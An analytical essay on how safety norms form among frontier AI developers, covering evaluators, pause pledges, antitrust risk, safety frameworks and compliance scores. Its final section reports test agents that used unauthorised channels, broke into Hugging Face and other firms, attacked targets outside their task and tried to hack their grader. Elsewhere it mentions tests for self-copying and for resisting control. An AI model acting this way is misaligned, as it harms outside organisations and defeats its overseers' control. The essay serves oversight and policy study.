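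AI developers have as much reason to cheat as the chemical companies did, and a norm among them would need at least as much enforcement as INPO provides. An insurer could provide some of that enforcement, as in the nuclear industry, if developers needed insurance to operate. But embarrassing executives in private worked for INPO partly because a regulator could act when they ignored INPO.

### Hiring, reputation and stigma

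Rewards can reduce the need for punishment. AI developers compete for skilled researchers, some of whom care how their employer handles safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" strategy, in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure then pushes its rivals to adopt it. When someone joins Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

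In the repeated game, this is like adding a bonus to every round in which a company holds back. If a good reputation were worth 2 points a round, holding back against a rival that also held back would earn 5, the same as cheating, and the dilemma would disappear. The bonus shrinks as rivals adopt the practice, because the practice no longer sets a company apart. But a company that then dropped it would stand out, and its reputation would suffer.

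The evidence so far is mixed on whether AI developers keep to norms while competing. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the company finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, although it earned the company credibility among people worried about AI safety. Anthropic later published a policy of not releasing models above certain capability levels until it had adequate safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies. Publishing such a policy is much easier than obeying it, and developers have not always kept these promises.

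Critics argue that the strategy intensifies the competition it is meant to make safer. Amodei accepts both that a leading company has more power to raise its rivals' standards and that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. That is a poor trade if, as he believes, the best practices are still far from good enough. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

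The forum post *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent* goes further and calls the plan a failure. It notes that Elon Musk's company xAI was founded in March 2023, before Anthropic had released Claude. Early restraint therefore did not keep new competitors out, but we can't tell from this how careful the industry would have been without Anthropic. Outsiders also can't check Amodei's account of hiring, because nobody has published the relevant figures. Hiring pressure probably works best for practices that researchers care about and can see, such as publishing safety research. A company is less likely to delay a lucrative product to please job candidates.

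Stigma is a harsher way to enforce a norm. If people came to regard work at a careless AI company as shameful, the company would have trouble finding staff, investors and suppliers, because they would worry about their own reputations. Stigma therefore resembles Axelrod's metanorm, since it also attaches to those who keep dealing with an offender. But if the public condemned all AI work equally, no company would gain by being more careful than its rivals, and the most conscientious employees might be the first to leave. Stigma is more useful when it attaches to one recognisable act, as it did when He Jiankui implanted edited embryos.

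### Evaluators inside the companies

A developer can hide a great deal from its rivals, so several proposals would give outsiders access to what it hides. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for each frontier developer to give an independent team continuing access similar to an employee's. The team would report incidents, examine how the company trains its models and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compares these teams to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He considers the teams the key to verifying any promise about pacing, or limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

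In the repeated game, evaluators reduce *L*, the number of rounds before rivals discover a breach. If rivals would need seven rounds to detect one on their own but an evaluator reports it after one round, two rounds of retaliation are enough to sustain a norm that would otherwise have failed. This works only if the evaluator is free to report what it finds.

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, by October 2026 six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Other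 evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in a single large training run. Transluce has six weeks and can't tell the public what it learns about models OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI says the arrangement fulfils its commitments under a White House accord, but three safety researchers the company had recently fired see the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's promise.

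These projects could still reveal dangerous behaviour in OpenAI's models. But they leave a large gap in enforcement, because none of the evaluators is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and that is what a rival most needs to know when deciding whether to hold back. Both companies also choose their own evaluators, whereas a nuclear operator can't replace INPO with a more lenient one. If someone other than the developer assigned evaluators from a common pool, companies could no longer choose lenient ones.

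Evaluators would also need a shared way to measure compliance. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree not to exceed a common ceiling on capability until they can monitor their models better. One of his suggested measures is perplexity, a score that is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of a text. But developers test on different data, so their scores aren't comparable. A company can also make a model more capable after its initial training without changing the score recorded at that stage. Pachocki therefore wants developers to combine several measures and agree on common standards. Without such standards, a developer could appear to stay under the ceiling while its models kept improving.

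### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that fears being the only one to hold back can make its promise conditional. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Bicchieri's definition of a norm includes this kind of conditional preference.

An insincere company would also promise to slow down only if all its rivals did. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival will always refuse. In Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus likewise accuses Anthropic of promoting an option it doesn't plan to take. Neither can prove bad faith, but both have identified a flaw in the promise, which is that any single rival can cancel it by refusing.

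A less demanding condition would make the promise easier to test. Suppose each of a company's five rivals has an 80 per cent chance of holding back, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold back is only 33 per cent, but the chance that at least three do is 94 per cent. A company that promised to hold back once three rivals did would probably have to act on that promise.

Verifying a pause would remain difficult. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos and that whoever continues in secret could take the lead. Countries have built systems for checking compliance with arms treaties, such as the one on intermediate-range missiles, but these took decades to develop. A credible pause would also have to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

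*Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and notifies other developers, who pause related work too. Everyone resumes after studying the capability, adding precautions and meeting agreed safety thresholds. The simplest version is voluntary and relies on public pressure, while stricter versions bind developers by contract. Han and his co-authors found some support for contracts of this kind in *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022). In their model, companies choose whether to commit, and only those that break a commitment face sanctions. This encourages safety, but a real agreement would still have to deal with a dangerous company that refused to join.

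Companies do sometimes slow down alone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI did so in August 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's systems. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI had its own reason to do this, because its research environments were not secure enough for the models it was training. Anthropic later said it had postponed the start of a training run from November to January. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original date or can confirm the new one. Rivals who can't verify the delay have little reason to match it, even if it was genuine.

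### Where restraint meets antitrust law

Competitors who agree to restrain themselves may also be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output that aren't part of a broader legitimate collaboration. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could put a coordinated pause in this category, because the labs would be agreeing not to develop and sell products.

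Courts might not accept safety as a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act does not allow companies to argue that competition itself is harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

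Under antitrust law, the features that make a norm enforceable also create the most legal risk. According to Felstead, a developer that decides on its own to pause under public pressure runs little risk. A formal agreement with notification, verification and penalties is much riskier, because those features prove that an agreement exists. Separate contracts with a common auditor would fall in between. Collective punishment is also risky. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against a guild of fashion designers whose members refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. AI developers who jointly refused to deal with a careless rival's partners would be running a similar boycott.

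A lawsuit is now testing how far these rules reach. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly on 12 September, when Amodei called for coordination and the heads of the other three publicly agreed with him. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less, but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

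The plaintiffs will need evidence of an agreement, because companies may lawfully act alike after reading each other's public statements. A norm that rests only on expectations, with no promises made, may therefore be legal. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman replied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work. He may be right about sharing research or inviting evaluators, but the same reasoning does not extend to an enforceable limit on development.

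Felstead sees two ways to reduce the legal risk. Antitrust agencies could explain when they would weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it outright, although private plaintiffs could still sue. Congress could also require developers to stop at specified levels of capability, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He doesn't want a general antitrust exemption, which could protect ordinary collusion in an industry that already has few competitors.

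*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that private bodies, licensed and overseen by the government, certify developers that choose to join. These bodies could also pass safety information between developers with less antitrust risk. In return, members would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A body could penalize a member by withdrawing this protection, a kind of penalty that Responsible Care lacked. Amodei rejects this kind of exchange. He argues, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that obeying safety rules should not shield AI companies from liability for harm they cause through carelessness.

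## Safety norms among frontier developers since 2019

AI developers adopted several safety practices before any law required them. They have released models in stages, published reports on the models' risks (known as system cards), let outsiders test models before release, and published safety frameworks that state which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

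| Practice | First use | How far it spread voluntarily | When it entered law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | February 2019, for GPT-2 | Some developers, for some models | No general law |
| System cards | April 2022, for DALL·E 2 | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic within 23 months | California, after 45 months |
| Outside testing for dangerous capabilities | March 2023, for GPT-4 | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing after 17 months | European Union, after 29 months |
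| Safety frameworks | September 2023, by Anthropic | Three developers had one after 8 months, and 16 companies had promised one | European Union after 23 months, California after 28 |

The European entries refer to a voluntary code of practice. It counts as law here because signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it meets binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

### Staged release

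In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a version about a twelfth of the full size. It feared that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two young researchers from Brown University had built and released their own copy.

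OpenAI never released GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, for download. From June 2020 customers could use it only through OpenAI's servers, at first after joining a waiting list. This let the company cut off people who abused the model, but also let it charge for access, so GPT-3 is poor evidence that OpenAI was following a norm.

Meta tried a version of staged release in February 2023, when it gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Someone leaked it within about a week. That July Meta offered the next version for download to almost anyone, and many software developers were delighted. If there had been a norm of staged release, Meta would have faced some consequence for this beyond criticism from safety researchers.

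The practice returned in 2026, when models became much more dangerous. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, for as little as $50 a run. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and in June publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November.

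A developer may hold back a model when the danger is clear, and a government may insist that it do so. But more than seven years after GPT-2, developers still have no shared rule for which models to release in stages or how long each stage should last.

### System cards

A system card describes the tests a developer ran on a model, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Researchers at Google had proposed a shorter document, the model card, in 2018. OpenAI published a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and a much fuller one for GPT-4 in March 2023. By March 2024 Google and Anthropic were publishing similar documents with their main models.

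Several cards were late or missing in 2025:

- OpenAI launched its deep research tool on 2 February and published the card 23 days later. It released GPT-4.1 in April without one.
- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published a six-page card 22 days later.
- xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a card six weeks later.

The companies' responses suggest that they knew they were expected to publish model cards. OpenAI explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and Google called its early release experimental. They would have had no reason to make these excuses if they thought nobody expected a card. In August, 60 British parliamentarians publicly accused Google of breaking an international commitment.

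Publishing system cards therefore comes close to meeting Bicchieri's definition of a norm. Developers could see that most of their rivals published cards, and knew that people would object if they didn't publish their own. But the sanction was weak. Criticism may have led companies to publish the missing documents sooner, but there is no sign that any of them lost significant business.

A developer can also meet the expectation with a card that reveals little, and the card can go out of date. Ball points out that developers now change their models almost weekly, sometimes with what amounts to a bug fix. If a rule applies to each new release, companies decide for themselves when a model has changed enough to count as new.

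### Outside testing

OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, early access to GPT-4 to see whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI published the results when it released the model in March 2023. This was the first prominent test of whether a model might escape human control, though other outsiders had tested earlier OpenAI models for harmful content.

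Promises of outside testing spread quickly among frontier developers. In July 2023, seven companies told the White House that both their own staff and outsiders would try to make their models misbehave, a practice called red-teaming. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US government's AI safety institute access to their models. By the end of that year, the US institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested a model from each company.

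It is harder to tell how thorough the tests were. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some of OpenAI's testers had only days to examine a new model, compared with months for GPT-4. A developer can keep up the practice while shortening the tests, much as NASA kept inspecting its O-rings while tolerating more damage to them.

The EU code requires signatories to use independent evaluators for the most capable models. It makes exceptions if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company can't find a qualified evaluator. California's law requires large developers only to disclose how much outsiders were involved.

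Outside testing is expected of a few leading companies, but not of the whole industry. The Future of Life Institute gave four of nine companies an F for risk assessment, a category that includes outside testing. Three of the four are Chinese, and the other is the French company Mistral. American developers don't seem to have shunned them for this.

### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. In it, the company defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous microbes, and said it would not train or deploy a model without the safeguards for that model's level. OpenAI followed after three months and Google DeepMind after eight.

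All three companies described their first versions as provisional. Karnofsky (2024) defends this approach in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He argues that it could take decades to understand the risks of AI as well as engineers understand those of nuclear reactors, so companies should publish rough commitments early and improve them with experience, as they do with products. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president. His argument helps explain why frameworks spread so fast, since a company could adopt one before it knew exactly what it was promising, though provisional promises are also easier to withdraw.

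In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each company also made the much more demanding promise to decide which risks were intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below that limit.

By the end of 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them Seoul signatories. xAI published a draft just in time for the Paris summit and said it would finish the framework within three months, but took more than six. Of the nine companies in the 2026 index, five had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Z.ai, a Chinese company that signed in Seoul, still had none, and the index recommended that Mistral, another signatory, publish a full one. The index gave both companies poor grades, but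 the Seoul commitments contained no formal penalties.

Legislators then made frameworks compulsory for some developers. The EU published its code in July 2025, and the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August. California's governor signed SB 53 in September, two years after Anthropic's first policy, and the law took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

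The California law requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Previously, a company that broke a voluntary promise faced only criticism. The developer still decides what to promise, however, and it can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Under the stricter EU code, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, although the company itself sets the criteria. Meta refused to sign the code but is still subject to the AI Act.

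Laws that apply above a fixed threshold can also miss important models. Ball notes that some proposed thresholds would not have covered the first reasoning models, which were clearly at the frontier, because developers had found a new way to improve models after their initial training. He would rather regulate companies than individual models. California's law combines the two approaches by placing its heaviest duties on high-revenue companies that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power.

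### How well companies kept their promises

The most detailed study of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), examined the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. The team divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company reported its model's limitations. A company scored 1 on an indicator if it had published enough evidence that it complied, and 0 if it hadn't. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

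The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple, the last to sign, scored 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 for the eight that joined two months later. Early signatories may have been more careful before they signed, so the scores can't show that signing changed anyone's behaviour.

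Scores on individual promises are more revealing:

| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it |
|---|---|
| It reports what its model can do | 16 of 16 |
| It reports uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 of 16 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Its red-teaming covers all the listed risks | 2 of 16 |
| It shares non-public safety information with the government | 2 of 16 |
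| It has a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 of 16 |

Every company described what its model could do, which also helps to sell the model. Far fewer showed that they had taken steps that cost money or gave outsiders more power over them. The weakest area was the security of model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. Eleven companies scored zero on it. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but the higher figure can't be right, because with eleven zeros and no full marks the average could not exceed 20.8 per cent.

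Cost doesn't explain every score. No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI, which is fairly cheap, and Wang and colleagues consider that promise especially vague. The study relied entirely on what companies had published by December 2024, so a zero means that outsiders had no evidence of compliance. A company could have excellent security and sensibly keep the details private. The lack of evidence is still a problem for a norm, because companies can't match a rival's restraint if they don't know about it.

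The AI Safety Index is more recent and more subjective. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a company survey. They graded each company from A to F in six areas, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety framework | Information sharing | Existential safety |
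|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D− | F |

Converted back into numbers, the grades average 1.6 for information sharing and 0.4 for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling extremely capable AI. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, in December 2025, four received lower overall grades, one received a higher grade and three received the same grade.

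The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and this affects what it measures. Companies can gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. However, those are only two of the 37 indicators, and the White House study shows the same pattern with a different method and mostly different companies. In both, companies do better at disclosing information than at limiting what they do.

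The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed those bans and sought defence work between 2024 and 2026.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

According to the Future of Life Institute, the same four companies have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a dangerous threshold. Some now make restraint depend on what their competitors do.

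Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keep the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations. The company argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do research on the most advanced models. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

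The policy still contains commitments for three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
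| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better precaution at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers the situation the industry is most likely to face, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless or secretive. Even if every rival were careful, Anthropic would need strong evidence of that before its commitment to delay applied. The burden of proof is on those who want to delay, as it was at NASA when engineers had to prove a launch unsafe. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so, but rivals can't rely on that as they could on a commitment.

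Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A revision later that year covered more dangers, including models that manipulate people or resist human control.

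Suppose that five developers have safeguards worth 80 points out of 100, and a sixth releases an equally capable model with safeguards worth 30. If all five had a clause like OpenAI's, each could lower its safeguards to 31. The first might reasonably say that this added little risk, because anyone who wanted to misuse such a model could already use the sixth company's. The next could say the same with more justification, and so on, until safeguards across the industry were barely better than the worst. Slow-building risks grow in this way, through steps that each seem to add little. The requirement to announce any reduction would at least let the other developers see the decline begin.

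The clauses have some value for norms because they put in writing the conditional preference that Bicchieri's definition requires. A conditional promise that a company will keep is also more useful than an unconditional one that it will abandon under pressure, as Anthropic did with its original promise. But Anthropic's second clause depends on good evidence about every rival with a highly capable model, so any one of those rivals can cancel it.

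Critics mostly see a broken promise. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, accuses companies of planning to release new systems even when this is demonstrably unsafe. That goes too far in Anthropic's case because, as GovAI points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguard. Mowshowitz describes more lasting damage in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He reports that many people who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any developer's safety promises. They see no reason for other developers to make such a commitment if the company best known for safety can't.

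### Learning or drifting

Barkett and colleagues proposed testing whether new safety information or competitors' actions prompted each change to a developer's policy. This test could be tried on Anthropic's policy, which has nine published versions.

In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) listed four cases in which it had fallen short during the first year. For example, one set of tests was three days late, and some tests did not use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. The company considered the risks minimal. It then lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. Few companies publish such a list, and the explanation is plausible, but the company loosened its schedule after failing to meet it.

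In May 2025, eight days before releasing the first model that required its next level of security, the company stopped requiring that level to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the dangers in question didn't depend on such people stealing a model. The February 2026 rewrite was openly a response to competition, which makes it look like drift on Barkett's test. However, the rewrite loosened the company's limits while also introducing regular risk reports and outside review of them. In April, a trust that helps oversee the company gained the power to demand such reviews.

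The threshold for recursive self-improvement has been the hardest to define. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024, split it in two in 2025 and revised it three times in 2026. Under the July version, the company can reach it by observing or expecting progress at double the normal rate, probably because AI is doing the research. In the policy's example, if computing power and better algorithms normally multiply effective compute ninefold in a year, double the rate means two years' progress in one, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

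METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in Anthropic's private version of the report. In the policy's example, that would mean about 76-fold growth instead of 81-fold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold, but no measurement of AI progress is precise enough to settle so small a difference.

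On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that outsiders can't check the forecasts because Anthropic has kept some of them confidential. The announcement was the most serious test so far of what a framework makes a company do. The policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and closer study of the models' behaviour, but it doesn't require the company to stop. Later that month Anthropic announced the delay to its next training run. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay will last at least six weeks, which Amodei considers substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Amodei lists such steps as voluntary.

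### Whether this amounts to fast norm formation

On a favourable reading, the industry has moved quickly. Safety frameworks went from one company's experiment to signed legislation in two years, about as long as biologists took to move from a pause on recombinant DNA research to detailed rules. Biologists had a single funder to enforce their rules, however, while AI companies were competing for customers. Ball predicted that the practices of leading developers would become a benchmark for others, and legislators largely wrote those companies' existing practices into law. Anthropic had hoped to influence other companies and the law in this way, and said in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* that some parts of its plan had worked and others had not.

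On a less favourable reading, only disclosure spread. Publishing a system card takes some staff time and occasionally embarrasses a company, while delaying a model can lose it customers. Disclosure became common and then compulsory, but the promise to stop, made in Anthropic's first policy and the Seoul commitments, weakened as the models became more dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) similarly argues that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

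The second reading fits the evidence better, though disclosure matters more than that reading implies. METR could question whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold only because the company had published one and let METR see the data. When rivals can see what a company does, they also notice cheating sooner, which makes more demanding forms of restraint easier to sustain. But disclosure does not produce restraint by itself, since companies promised less between 2023 and 2026 even as they published more.

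The law could even encourage companies to promise less, because once a state can fine a company for breaking its framework, a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise only what it is sure to deliver. There is no direct evidence that this caused the recent retreat, and Anthropic gives a different reason for its own. But Anthropic addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so a state may not be able to enforce the company's more ambitious plans.

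Publishing a safety framework now meets the definition of a norm among the leading American developers, and in California a breach can be expensive. Stopping when a framework's limits are reached is not a norm, because developers don't expect one another to do it and a company that withdraws its promise to stop loses little. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026, and in July it again came first in the AI Safety Index, with the same C+ as before.

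## How the call to slow AI development spread in 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it the same month he founded xAI, and no leading developer paused. In September 2026 the leaders of four rival developers, including Musk, agreed within nine hours that AI development should slow. Events before and after that day help show whether the leaders were following one another, whether an accident had changed their minds, and whether their companies then gave anything up.

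Dario Amodei, whose essay started the exchange in September, still thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. He writes that its value always depended on what developers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents, deceive people in significant ways or carry out significant cyberattacks, so studying them for those dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do show these dangers, and he thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

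This argument is stronger for research than for institutions. Developers could have used a pause in 2023 to agree on a common measure of capability or to set up independent inspections. In 2026 they still had no common measure and had barely begun on inspections. Waiting also made it harder for them to slow down. By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had filed to go public.

### The Hugging Face incident

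On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The agents were taking cybersecurity tests and, according to Business Standard, had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models because the company wanted to find the limit of their abilities. They communicated through channels that OpenAI had not authorised, reached the internet and got into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. By Amodei's account, they attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed and tried to hack the system that graded them.

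The agents also broke into three other companies, which *OpenAI сповільнила навчання нових ШІ-моделей після неочікуваного злому* (2026), a Ukrainian report by Інше ТВ, does not name. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. By late September it had reported a fourth, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident (Infosecurity Magazine).

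The incident did little damage, but people could trace that damage to its cause, so it falls somewhere between a near miss and visible harm. In Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, hearing about a harmless near miss tended to make people bolder. This incident made at least some people more careful, perhaps because they described what could have happened as well as what did. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

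OpenAI reacted first, with the August training pause described earlier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the incident and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's new monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it covered, and tighter security delayed research. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with stronger safeguards, about two weeks after announcing the pause.

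### Warnings from the staff

In late July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept each company from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

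Nobody who signed promised to slow down, so signing required little of them, but the signatures may still have been useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. The poll in the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues had a similar effect. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that developers might have to pace themselves.

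Two other leaders made proposals that month. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, suggested an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Musk suggested that competitors review one another's models before releasing them.

The warnings became blunter in September. On September 6, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay, *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* reports that he also hopes voluntary slowdowns will become more common until developers have a shared set of safety standards. Two days later, OpenAI said its AI agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers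 did (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

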